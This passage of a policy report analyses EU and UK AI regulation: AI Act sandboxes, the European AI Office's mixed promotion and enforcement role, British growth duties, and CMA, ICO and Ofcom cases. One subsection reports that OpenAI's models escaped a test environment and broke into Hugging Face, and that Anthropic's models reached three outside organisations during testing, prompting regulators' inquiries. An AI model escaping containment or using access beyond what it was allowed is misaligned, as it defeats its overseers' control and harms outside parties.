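The final recitals state clearly that leaving a sandbox is not an approval and creates no presumption that a product complies with the Act. Misunderstandings are still likely. Market surveillance authorities must take exit reports positively into account, and Article 57 makes no exception for reports that list serious incidents. Officials who ran a sandbox project may also be subject to the cognitive capture that Allen describes.

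Sandbox participation could mislead customers more easily than officials. The company could truthfully state in a brochure that its hiring tool had completed a national AI sandbox, and most employers buying the tool would assume that the government had found it safe. Article 57 does not restrict how companies advertise their participation. Companies assess their own hiring tools, so no outside assessor has to read the exit report before a tool goes on sale.

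Publishing the reports would help, but both the company and the authority must agree to it. Even the Commission needs the company's agreement to see one. A company can therefore keep an unflattering report from its customers and from other countries' regulators, who might have learned most from it. The draft let authorities publish non-confidential key findings. The EDPS asked whether they could do so only after a company had refused to release the full report.

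Companies would be less frank without this secrecy, because competitors could read about their failures. But one of the main justifications for sandboxes is that regulators learn from them, and what they learn is much less useful if it stays within one authority. A fair compromise would be for authorities to publish every serious incident and what they did about it, leaving out the company's technical secrets.

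### Exemptions in other sandboxes

On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed a recommendation on sandboxes in general, which goes further than the AI Act. Under it, authorities can use sandboxes to grant temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Under the recommendation, member states should also set clear conditions on who can take part and who is liable, and have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm.

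The Commission's proposed recommendation does not allow an AI sandbox to waive the AI Act. A recommendation is not binding, and Europalov reported that the Commission presented this one as a framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. But many AI products also have to follow national laws. The maker of a delivery robot could get advice on the AI Act in one sandbox and a temporary exemption from national traffic rules in another. Article 57 does not affect such schemes. This combination would be closer to the exemptions planned for Britain's AI Growth Lab than to anything in the AI Act.

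Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls the Commission's proposal of September 2026 "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". If a firm causes no damage or injury while exempt from a rule, officials may conclude that the rule was unnecessary. They might be right, and a supervised trial gives them better evidence than lobbyists do. But a short trial with a few closely supervised firms could miss rare accidents, and the firms would have a strong reason to behave well until it ended.

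The Commission prepared no impact assessment for its proposal, according to a Dutch government note in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), but the recommendation includes guidance on collecting and analysing the results of experiments. If governments judge the new sandboxes mainly by the money firms raise, as researchers have mostly done with fintech sandboxes, they will gather plenty of evidence for loosening rules but very little about the harm those rules had prevented.

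## How the European AI Office combines promotion and enforcement

The AI Office in Brussels, rather than national authorities, supervises general-purpose models and many of the products that large developers build on them. It has also had the task of promoting AI since the European Commission founded it in January 2024. Unlike the UK institute and the US centre, it can use legal powers against the companies whose models it tests. Its record should eventually show more clearly than theirs whether one body can both promote AI and enforce rules on it.

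### Who runs the office

The office is part of the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the Commission's department for digital policy. Under its founding decision, the office must follow that department's annual management plan. The office's head answers to the department's director-general, who answers to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. The commissioners are jointly responsible for formal decisions such as fines.

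Virkkunen is in charge of both promotion and enforcement. In October 2025, she presented a plan to bring AI into key industries and make European businesses more competitive (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*). A year later, she announced the first use of the AI Office's enforcement powers. Moving staff between units would still leave her in charge of both.

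The Commission set up the office by restructuring an existing AI unit. Euronews (2024) reported that it would have five departments and 140 staff, about 80 of whom the Commission still had to recruit. The European Commission's *European AI Office*, a web page updated since May 2026, lists six units, plus one adviser on science and another on international affairs. The structure has otherwise changed little, and the one new unit, for health and life sciences, mainly promotes AI. The table draws partly on the descriptions in TechRepublic's *What is the EU’s AI Office?*

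| Unit | Main work | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and Compliance | Consistent application of the AI Act, investigations and penalties | Protection |
| AI Safety | Risks and testing of the most capable models | Protection |
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Research funding | Promotion |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Helping companies develop and adopt AI | Promotion |
| AI for Societal Good | Uses of AI that benefit the public | Promotion |
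| AI in Health and Life Science | Uses of AI in medicine and biology | Promotion |

Counting units makes the office look more promotional than it is. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that in 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit. An equal split between the six units would give each about 23 people. But Virkkunen's figures don't show how many of the other 100 or so staff investigate companies and how many help them.

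Reports of the safety team's size differ slightly. Stan (2026) counted 36 people in late July (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Three days later, the Associated Press reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, ABC News, 2026). Yet in late September the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40, according to Uuk (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). The recruits may not have started by then, or they may have joined other units. The UK institute has more than twice as many technical staff as this unit has people.

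The founding decision did not give enforcement its own budget. An earlier draft had included a separate budget line for the office, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement*. The final version staffs the office with officials from elsewhere in DG CONNECT and funds its operating costs from the AI part of the Digital Europe Programme, which mostly helps businesses and governments adopt digital technology. Testing a dangerous model can therefore compete for money with projects that promote AI adoption.

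Support for industry costs far more than supervision. The Commission announced about €1 billion for the Apply AI Strategy. If the safety unit's 40 staff each cost €150,000 a year, the unit would cost €6 million a year. This gap suggests that the Commission could afford a much larger safety unit if it could find enough experts. It is weak evidence of the Commission's priorities, because supporting industry means paying for computers and research, while the cost of enforcement is mostly salaries.

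### New powers over models and products

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, interview a company's staff, remove a model from the EU market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. Officials can require access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it. They can inspect and change the model's internal state while they use it, and they can require more access than the company gives its own employees. They can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what they were doing, because the company could otherwise watch the tests and train its next model to pass them.

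A company normally has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. In an urgent case, where there is a risk of serious harm, the Commission can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the company broke the law.

The Digital Omnibus on AI extended the office's authority from models to finished products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the office sole competence over an AI system if the same company, or companies in the same group, made both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The office therefore oversees a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, while a national authority usually oversees an unrelated start-up's app that uses the same model. The office also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search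 engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions to the office's sole competence, including AI in regulated products, policing, border control, courts and financial institutions.

For the products it supervises, the office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority. It can carry out inspections remotely or on site, make a company's promises legally binding and order a product off the market. If national authorities ask it to act, it has four months to tell them whether it will, and must give reasons if it refuses. National authorities can therefore challenge the office if it seems reluctant to act against a company, although they cannot take over the case.

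The Omnibus gave the office more work without guaranteeing more staff. A recital calls for adequate resources, including enough permanent experts, but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. The Commission also became responsible for checking some of these products before sale, where the law requires an outside assessment. If such a product later caused harm, the office would have to investigate something the Commission had passed.

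### Advising a company and later investigating it

The Omnibus also lets the office open a regulatory sandbox at EU level. Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps, would get priority. But the sandbox is for products under the office's supervision, and few small companies train a general-purpose model or run a very large platform. Large developers might therefore still get many of the places.

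In the EU-level sandbox, the AI Office would normally both advise a company and investigate it, because the office has sole competence over the products it would admit. In a national sandbox, a different authority from the one that advised the company may later investigate the product.

Suppose a company with 200 employees trains its own model and builds a chatbot that advises people on their debts. In the sandbox, officials suggest a warning for customers in serious difficulty and judge the final version adequate. Six months after launch, journalists find that the chatbot has been telling these customers to take out expensive new loans. The office could still investigate, but the company could show the exit report, and officials would have to decide whether the company had ignored their advice or the advice had been bad.

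Staff investigating a company they had advised would know which problems they had warned it about and could quickly spot changes it had made since. But to avoid admitting their own mistake, they might go easy on the company or blame it too readily.

When the Commission hires outside experts to test a model, it already has to consider whether they have had a contract with the model's provider, or with another provider, during at least the previous 12 months. Those rules do not cover the office's own officials, and the Omnibus provision on the EU-level sandbox does not require separate teams for advice and investigation. The office could require separate teams itself before it admits the first company to the sandbox.

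The office's other support for industry could cause a similar conflict. When the office was new, DG CONNECT's director-general, Roberto Viola, described plans for AI factories, which give companies access to EU supercomputers to train large models. He said start-ups were already using the supercomputers and that he wanted large companies to join them (Greenacre, 2024, *European Commission launches artificial intelligence office to enforce new rules*). If a model from one of these projects turned out to be dangerous, the office would have to act against a company it had helped.

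### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 first tested the new powers. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as reported in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

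Virkkunen did not name the two companies. On 9 October she told the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The panel held a special meeting on loss of control that day, according to the European Commission.

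On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could begin that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The requests are reasonable evidence that the office is willing to enforce the Act. It used its powers within ten weeks of getting them, against two of the world's leading developers, when it could have accepted what they had volunteered. Shortly before the requests became public, however, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

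The case may end without a penalty even if the office pursues it hard. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption would also be harder for a company to rely on if the model was already on the market. If the exemption does apply, a tougher office would not help, and the law would need to change.

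The case is also a weak test of the dual mandate, because the office's promotional task is to support European competitiveness and both companies are American. Penalising them might even please European rivals. An investigation of a European developer that trained its model on an EU supercomputer would be a much better test of whether promotion makes the office lenient.

Enforcement against American companies is politically difficult for a different reason. The Associated Press noted in July that large EU fines on US technology companies had annoyed President Trump, and that Europe depends heavily on American software. The New York Times reported in September that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to tighten AI regulation, partly because of the economic and geopolitical costs if other countries did not follow. If the Commission drops the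 case after pressure from Washington, trade policy will explain the decision better than the office's innovation mandate.

### Whether an independent agency would do better

An independent EU agency could open a case without asking commissioners who are also responsible for industry and trade. Politicians can reasonably consider possible costs to the economy when they write a law, but those costs are a poor reason to ignore a company that has broken it. The agency's director could also have a fixed term, and its budget could be separate from any programme for spreading AI. Hanretty and Koop found that competition authorities with more formal independence did better work, which gives this proposal some support.

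Viola defended the dual mandate in 2024 as a way "to always look at the two sides of the coin". His practical reasons for keeping the office in the Commission were more persuasive. DG CONNECT already had experts on algorithms in the teams that enforce the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets, and it ran the supercomputing programme. A new agency would have had to hire or borrow such experts.

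Sharing a department does not guarantee that these teams work together. ChatGPT now falls under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. According to Uuk's summary, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface sees the main remaining gap as institutional and wants the AI Office and the platform team to connect their risk assessments. If they struggle to connect them inside one department, doing so would probably be harder with a separate agency that had its own confidentiality rules.

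The Commission has also shown that a political body can punish powerful companies while supporting industry. In July 2026 the Associated Press reported billions of euros in EU fines on large technology companies and record investment in AI infrastructure within the same week. The fines weaken the claim that only an independent agency would be willing to penalize powerful companies, at least when those companies are foreign.

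Moving the office out of the Commission would take years. It would require a new EU law, and the negotiations could reopen the powers that the Commission gained in August 2026. Since its *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice has also limited how much discretion the Commission can hand to other bodies. An agency could still fine companies, as the European Securities and Markets Authority already fines credit rating agencies, but lawmakers would have to define its powers narrowly. Narrow powers are harder to define for AI, because the office has to judge whether a company has done enough about risks that nobody has seen before.

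## UK growth duties and the government's steers to regulators

The European commissioner for technology is in charge of both promoting AI and enforcing the AI Act. British ministers have less control over the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom, which decide their own cases. Since late 2024 ministers have pressed all three to support growth, partly through published priorities, and have replaced the CMA's chair. The ICO and Ofcom also have a legal duty to consider growth, which earlier governments introduced.

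### The growth duty

Section 108 of the *Deregulation Act 2015* requires regulators to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth" when they use certain powers. In particular, they must consider how important it is for growth that they act proportionately and only when needed. Parliament therefore picked out restraint as the main way for a regulator to help the economy. A regulator may also count growth from breaking up a monopoly or stopping a fraud, but the section does not mention it.

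The Act's explanatory notes trace the duty partly to a review that found regulators tended to treat growth as secondary to their statutory duties. This was unsurprising, since those duties were mostly about protection.

The duty took effect on 29 March 2017. It applies only to functions that ministers list in *The Economic Growth (Regulatory Functions) Order 2017*. An amending order of 2024 added Ofcom and the energy and water regulators.

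| Regulator | Growth duty | Work outside the duty |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | None | All of it |
| ICO | Since March 2017 | Freedom of information |
| Ofcom | Since 21 May 2024 | Competition powers shared with the CMA; certain mergers; online safety until 5 April 2026 |

Leaving the competition powers that Ofcom shares with the CMA out of the growth duty makes sense. Otherwise the outcome of a case could depend on which regulator took it, because only Ofcom would have to consider growth.

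The temporary exemption for online safety matters more for AI, because the Online Safety Act covers some chatbots. In March 2026, Ofcom officials had no legal duty to consider growth when deciding whether to open a case under the Act, but by the end of April they did. Ofcom's powers did not change when the exemption ended, so a sudden fall in online safety cases afterwards would be better evidence against the duty than most. It would still be imperfect, because ministers had already been pressing Ofcom about growth for more than a year.

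The UK government's *Draft growth duty statutory guidance* says that the growth duty does not excuse regulators from their other duties and is not meant to pursue growth "at the expense of necessary protections". Regulators still have to decide which protections are necessary.

Suppose the ICO finds that a company has trained its software on customers' records without telling them. The ICO could order the company to delete the software, or to inform the customers and remove the records of anyone who objects. If both orders would protect people equally well, the cost to the company is a good reason to choose the milder one. If only deletion would protect them, the guidance does not justify avoiding it.

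The Department for Business and Trade's *Growth duty*, the official page on the guidance, leaves this balancing to regulators as "independent and experienced bodies". In 2016 Parliament passed a requirement for regulators to report on how the duty affects their work, but ministers had not brought it into force when the department last updated the page in May 2024. Instead, the department had agreed performance measures with regulators. These may show how quickly a regulator issues licences, but are unlikely to show which investigations it dropped because of the duty.

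### The ICO's duty to consider innovation

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives the ICO a second duty. When it applies data protection law, it must have regard to the desirability of promoting innovation and competition, as far as it considers them relevant to the case. It must have regard on the same basis to the prevention of crime, public and national security, and the fact that children may be less aware of the risks to their data.

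Data protection ranks above everything on that list. The ICO's principal objective under the Act is to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and to promote public trust in how organisations use it. An AI company whose product depends on breaking data protection law cannot use the product's novelty as a defence.

But the ranking is less strict than it looks, because an "appropriate" level of protection need not be the highest one. The ICO already has to consider the interests of the organisations that hold the data, as well as those of the people the data describes, when deciding what is appropriate. An official could therefore justify leniency under the principal objective without mentioning innovation.

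The last Conservative government also wanted the power to set strategic priorities for the ICO. Labour left this power out of the 2025 Act, so ministers have had weaker formal influence over the ICO than over Ofcom.

### The pressure on regulators since 2024

On 24 December 2024, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wrote to regulators with his chancellor, Rachel Reeves, and his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds. They asked what each regulator was doing for growth and what more it could do. Ofcom's chief executive and chair, Dawes and Grade (2025), replied in January that "good regulation and economic growth go hand in hand", particularly at a time of rapid technological innovation. Dawes (2026) used almost the same words to ministers in June 2026. This answer evidently let Ofcom agree with the government without promising to change how it enforced the law.

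The CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, stepped down on 21 January 2025, less than halfway through a five-year term. The government appointed Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business, as interim chair. Ministers did not accuse Bokkerink of misconduct. Reeves said that he had made way for someone who shared the government's strategic direction, so few people took his departure to be voluntary.

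Gurr's background attracted attention because the CMA was then investigating cloud computing, a market in which Amazon is a leading supplier and on which AI companies depend. It had also just gained new powers over the largest technology companies. Gurr could not decide the outcome of the cloud investigation, which an independent panel was running. But he could influence the CMA's priorities, and its staff knew why the government had appointed him.

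The episode also shows a weakness in the research on regulators' independence. Hanretty and Koop counted how often chief executives left within six months of a change of government. Bokkerink was a chair, and he left six and a half months after Labour took office, so their measure would have missed what was probably the clearest recent case of political pressure on a British regulator.

In a March 2025 action plan, the Treasury blamed regulators for complexity, uncertainty and too much caution, and promised to cut the administrative cost of regulation to business by 25 per cent before the end of the Parliament. On AI, the plan relied largely on regulators' own offers, such as the ICO's proposal for a single set of rules for people who develop or use AI. The National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026) counted at least ten cross-government initiatives since 2005 to support growth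 by making regulation cheaper.

In May 2025, ministers gave the CMA its strategic steer, asking it to put growth and investment at the centre of its work, act faster and more predictably, and consider whether authorities abroad were already dealing with a global problem. In the passage most relevant to AI, they asked it to use its new digital markets powers flexibly and proportionately. The steer does not bind the CMA, whose legal duty is to promote competition for the benefit of consumers. But the request to consider action by authorities abroad could affect AI a great deal, because most of the industry's big deals involve American companies that other authorities also examine.

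The government gives Ofcom its priorities in formal statements, which Ofcom must by law consider and answer in writing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Proposed Statement of Strategic Priorities* for telecoms, radio spectrum and post called growth "the primary objective of this government". In a separate 2025 statement on online safety, the government also asks for innovation, but in technology that keeps users safe. Ofcom could promote that kind of innovation with little conflict, since the products themselves protect users.

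In June 2026 the UK technology secretary set Ofcom specific growth goals for the coming year. *Ofcom growth goals* (Kendall, 2026) covers six areas, including "AI innovation in telecoms" but not online safety. So although Ofcom has to consider growth when it deals with a harmful chatbot, ministers have not given it a growth goal for that work.

### The AI Growth Lab

Liz Kendall proposed the AI Growth Lab in October 2025. It would let companies test promising AI products under real conditions while officials suspended or changed rules that stood in the way. The proposal named health care, professional services, transport and advanced manufacturing as early candidates. Either the government or individual regulators could run the tests. Companies would need a licence, and officials could stop a test or fine a company that broke the licence conditions.

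Suppose the law required a qualified surveyor to inspect every house before a certain kind of sale. A company could get permission to use an AI tool to assess 500 houses from photographs, while surveyors checked the same houses separately. If the tool found at least as many serious faults as the surveyors did, the government could change the rule for everyone. A sandbox under the EU's AI Act could help the company document its tool but could not suspend the Act's requirements.

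Kendall's proposal ruled out weakening some protections, including consumer rights, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. How much this reassures people will depend on how officials decide which rules these protections cover. The rule about surveyors exists to protect buyers, so officials could treat it as a consumer protection that nobody may suspend, or as an outdated way to provide that protection. The company and any minister who wants the lab to succeed will prefer the second interpretation.

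The AI Growth Lab needs new legislation. In May 2026 the government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create sandboxes across the economy. The UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) describes "temporary rule changes" and clearer routes from a successful trial to permanent change. The first labs would favour products that fit the government's industrial strategy and its plans for British AI. The government's guide to the sandboxes says that large firms can also take part if their product is genuinely innovative.

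In September the chancellor, John Healey, promised that the powers would be ready to use in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). The bill does not appear to have reached Parliament by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the government has begun planning a narrower sandbox for AI agents that defend computer networks. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced it in October, in a package that also gave the UK institute an extra £120 million.

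### From considering growth to supporting it

The same bill would strengthen the growth duty. According to the progress report, regulators would have to "actively support economic growth" alongside their core responsibilities. Ministers would get statutory powers to issue steers, and regulators would have to report on what they had done. These changes would bring the growth duty closer to a statutory objective. Luke Murphy, a Labour MP, had introduced a bill in March 2025 to make growth an objective for certain regulators, but it got no further than its first reading (Westminster Brief, *Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill*, 2025).

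The government has described the stronger duty in ways that are hard to reconcile. City AM's *Ministers to be handed 'statutory powers' to steer regulator's growth agenda* quotes it as giving regulators a "clear, statutory mandate to prioritise growth". The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King's Speech 2026 briefing* (2026) quotes it as saying that regulators "must continue to prioritise their core duties". A regulator cannot prioritise both in a case where they conflict. If the bill leaves unclear which comes first, judges may have to decide, and regulators will probably be cautious about expensive enforcement until they do.

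### How the instruments affect a decision

| Instrument | Regulator | Legal force | Main risk in ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth duty | ICO, Ofcom | Must consider growth | A court strikes down the decision |
| Innovation and competition duty | ICO | Must consider them where relevant | A court strikes down the decision |
| Statement of strategic priorities | Ofcom | Must consider it and reply in writing | A court case, or a dispute with ministers |
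| Strategic steer | CMA | Not binding | Criticism, or a new chair |
| Growth goals and performance reviews | Ofcom and other key regulators | Goals not binding in themselves | A bad review |

Officials can usually protect themselves against a court case over a have-regard duty by explaining how they considered growth. In most cases the duty probably only adds a paragraph to the decision. But an official who finds that paragraph hard to write may choose a smaller fine or drop the case, and the public would never know. Campaigners can also sue if a regulator gives growth so much weight that the decision defeats the purpose of a protective law.

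The CMA must decide a merger case on whether the deal would substantially lessen competition, so a company cannot win by citing the government's steer to support investment. The steer can have more influence earlier, when the CMA chooses which deals to examine, and later, when it decides which promises from the companies to accept.

Appointments affect many decisions at once. Bokkerink's departure made it clear to the heads of other regulators that a lack of enthusiasm for growth could end a career. The influence of the CMA's chair may also increase. DLA Piper (2026) explains that a planned Competition Reform Bill would give the CMA's board a role in decisions on mergers and market investigations, which independent panels now lead. Ministers appoint the board's chair. People chosen by the government would then have a more direct say in investigations like the one into cloud computing, although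 the law still would not let ministers decide them.

Performance reviews give ministers a regular chance to ask regulators about growth. All key regulators have had a first review led by a minister, and the government now plans two a year. It has also published a dashboard of performance figures. If the multitask theory is right, regulators will work hardest on whatever these figures measure, such as the speed of decisions, even when a case needs a slower, more thorough investigation. Faster decisions can still benefit the public, for instance by getting a useful medical device to patients sooner.

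Public criticism has no legal force, but it takes ministers almost no effort and can reach a regulator in the middle of a case. Ofcom now reports to ministers every January on what it does for growth. In its 2026 letter, it insisted that this work would not weaken its tougher action on online safety, according to MLex's *UK regulator Ofcom updates growth agenda amid expanding online safety burden* (2026). Ofcom evidently felt it had to give this assurance because it knows that people doubt it.

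### Whether regulators needed the pressure

The government argues that British regulators had become too cautious and that nobody was measuring the harm this caused. More than four in ten innovative businesses reported in 2024 that regulation was a barrier to innovation, and only 41 per cent of businesses trusted the advice they got from regulators. When ministers extended the growth duty in 2024, one told the House of Lords that better regulation could lower costs for businesses and so raise growth (Parallel Parliament, *Economic Growth (Regulatory Functions) (Amendment) Order 2024*, 2024). The survey figures are a fair reason to write clearer guidance but a weaker reason to reduce enforcement, because a rule that businesses find burdensome can still be worth having.

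*Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) makes a better case, based on incentives. Government departments face constant demands for new rules, but businesses and public services bear most of the cost, which falls outside the departments' own budgets. The smallest firms spend about 18 times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized firms. If this is right, growth is being neglected, and a duty to consider it corrects the balance. The argument is strongest for AI start-ups, which have few lawyers, and weakest for the large developers whose models cause the most concern.

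Critics doubt both that the campaign is safe and that it works. Wildlife and Countryside Link, a coalition of environmental charities, opposed extending the duty to the water regulator in its *Submission on the Economic Growth (Regulatory Functions) (Amendment) Order 2024*. It was concerned about pollution, but someone worried about AI could likewise argue that a regulator whose protective work already looks weak should not get another task. The evidence of success is also thin. Figueiredo (2026) notes in *UK tech regulators strained by growth agenda ahead of shouldering more duties* that the public spending watchdog could not determine whether regulators' work had materially affected growth. She adds that companies struggle to tell how the focus on growth will affect enforcement. In June 2026, MPs on the Public Accounts Committee found that the government lacked a "robust plan" for cutting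 the cost of regulation, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026).

Carr (2026), in *The Regulating for Growth Bill*, thinks a stronger duty is unlikely to change regulators' decisions unless other things change too. He thinks the bill has a reasonably good chance of helping rules adapt faster, though he has doubts about whether it can quickly make successful sandbox changes permanent. He also expects it to make regulation more complicated. If he is right about the duty, it will disappoint ministers and do little of the damage that critics fear. The sandbox powers would then deserve the most attention, because they can remove a protection directly.

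A cap on the cost of regulation could have a larger effect than either. The 25 per cent target covers administrative costs, such as filling in forms to prove that a product complies. Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) reports that in November ministers appointed a chair for the Better Regulation Executive, a central body they have revived to oversee this target. The Treasury estimates that meeting the target would save £5.6 billion a year. Kingman and Vadera want the government to hold down policy costs as well, meaning the cost of doing what the rules require. For a chatbot company, these include safety testing and the staff who handle dangerous conversations. Under their proposal, a new requirement for safety testing would have to be offset by savings from other rules, however much harm it prevented.

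## How the CMA, ICO and Ofcom have handled AI under growth duties

If the government's growth campaign weakened British regulators, their treatment of AI companies should have softened after the winter of 2024–25, when ministers wrote to regulators about growth and the CMA's chair left. The three regulators' legal positions differ enough for a rough comparison. The ICO has had a growth duty since 2017, Ofcom has had to consider growth in online safety cases only since April 2026, and the CMA has a government steer but no growth duty.

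### The CMA's five partnership cases

The CMA began studying foundation models, the large general-purpose models that AI products run on, in May 2023 and published its first report that September. Linklaters' *Oops, AI did it again* (2024) describes the report as cautious, with the CMA hoping to "guide not force" the market towards good outcomes. By April 2024 the CMA was much more worried. Its *Update Paper* (2024) noted that rivals claimed to match or beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on some tests, which suggests healthy competition. But officials had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

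The tone changed again in March 2025, when Almond and Hayter (2025) wrote for the ICO and the CMA, in *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*, that foundation models could "drive economic growth and transform our lives for the better". But tone is a poor measure of oversight, since it had already shifted sharply between 2023 and 2024 without any new mandate. The CMA's decisions on particular deals are better evidence.

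| Deal | Review began | Review closed | Legal reason for closing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | April 2024 | May 2024 | Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | April 2024 | September 2024 | A merger, but no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | April 2024 | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' market share were too small |
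| Alphabet (Google) and Anthropic | July 2024 | November 2024 | Alphabet had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | December 2023 | March 2025 | Microsoft had not moved from material influence to control |

British merger law applies only if one company gains enough influence over another and the deal is big enough. The lowest level that counts is material influence, which a large minority shareholder might have over a company's strategy. The next level is de facto control, and moving up to it from material influence counts as a new merger. In 2024 a deal was big enough if the target had UK sales above £70 million, or if the two companies together supplied at least 25 per cent of some product in the UK and the deal increased that share.

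The CMA closed its case on Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic because Anthropic's British sales were too small, so it never had to decide how much influence the investment gave Amazon. The size test is based on current sales in Britain, and an AI developer can become very important before it has many.

The CMA read the law most boldly in the Inflection case. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of the start-up's staff, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and licensed its technology without buying the company. The CMA decided that this was still a merger, which showed other companies that they could not avoid review by hiring a team instead of buying a company. It then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few British users and Inflection was not a strong rival to Microsoft.

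The OpenAI case took 15 months. The CMA opened it shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and then rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had offered him a job in between. Officials concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which was too long ago to challenge, so they still had to decide whether it now controlled the company. In January 2025 the two companies loosened Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power. On 5 March the CMA decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's commercial policy.

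Foxglove, a campaign group that takes legal action against technology companies, suspected that the decision was political. It pointed out that the CMA had kept the case open for over a year, then closed it within weeks of a former Amazon executive becoming chair. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, replied that the decision was about jurisdiction and that nobody should read it as a clean bill of health for the partnership.

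Bamford's argument is somewhat stronger. The CMA closed the other four cases while Marcus Bokkerink was still chair and before ministers sent their letter in December 2024. Officials decide at this stage whether a deal qualifies as a merger, and the change to the computing arrangement gave them a reason unrelated to British politics. But whether heavy influence amounts to control is a matter of judgement, and political pressure could affect a close judgement without leaving evidence.

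The CMA does not appear to have opened another public review of an AI partnership since, and may soon find it harder to open one. In its March 2025 action plan, the government promised to consult on making the tests for material influence and market share more predictable. If Parliament narrows these tests, deals like Microsoft's with Inflection could escape review even if officials are not lenient.

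### Google's AI answers

The CMA has done more about AI through a newer power, which since January 2025 has let it give a company "strategic market status" in a digital market and then impose rules on its conduct, with fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. It began investigating Google's search business on 14 January 2025, a week before Bokkerink left, and gave Google that status in October. The designation covers AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results, and the chat-style AI Mode, but not Google's Gemini assistant. That gap will grow if people start asking assistants the questions they used to type into a search engine.

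In June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews without losing their place in ordinary search results (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). Two weeks later it required Google to rank results objectively and share data with other services (Saran, 2026, *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search*). In September it revised its proposals on how people choose a search provider on Android phones and in Chrome, describing the new version as stronger (CMA, 2026). It published the responses to that consultation on 26 October (*Google's general search services*, 2026).

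A regulator anxious to please technology investors would probably have delayed. Google is also extending the publishers' controls worldwide, so the CMA moved ahead of authorities elsewhere, although ministers had asked it to consider whether those authorities were already dealing with global problems.

The search orders are still a fairly easy test for a regulator under pressure to support growth. They cost one very large American company money and help British publishers and smaller search firms, so the CMA could defend them to ministers as good for growth. A harder test would be a case where protecting consumers meant delaying an investment the government wanted.

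### The ICO's supervision of AI developers

Before 2025, while already under the growth duty, the ICO took formal action against a few companies over AI and biometrics, the use of faces, fingerprints and other bodily traits to identify people. In May 2022 it fined Clearview AI, an American company that had built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet, about £7.5 million. In October 2023 it sent Snap a preliminary notice over its chatbot, My AI, because it thought the company had not properly assessed the risks to users' privacy. It closed the case in May 2024, after Snap did a fuller assessment. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to record staff attendance.

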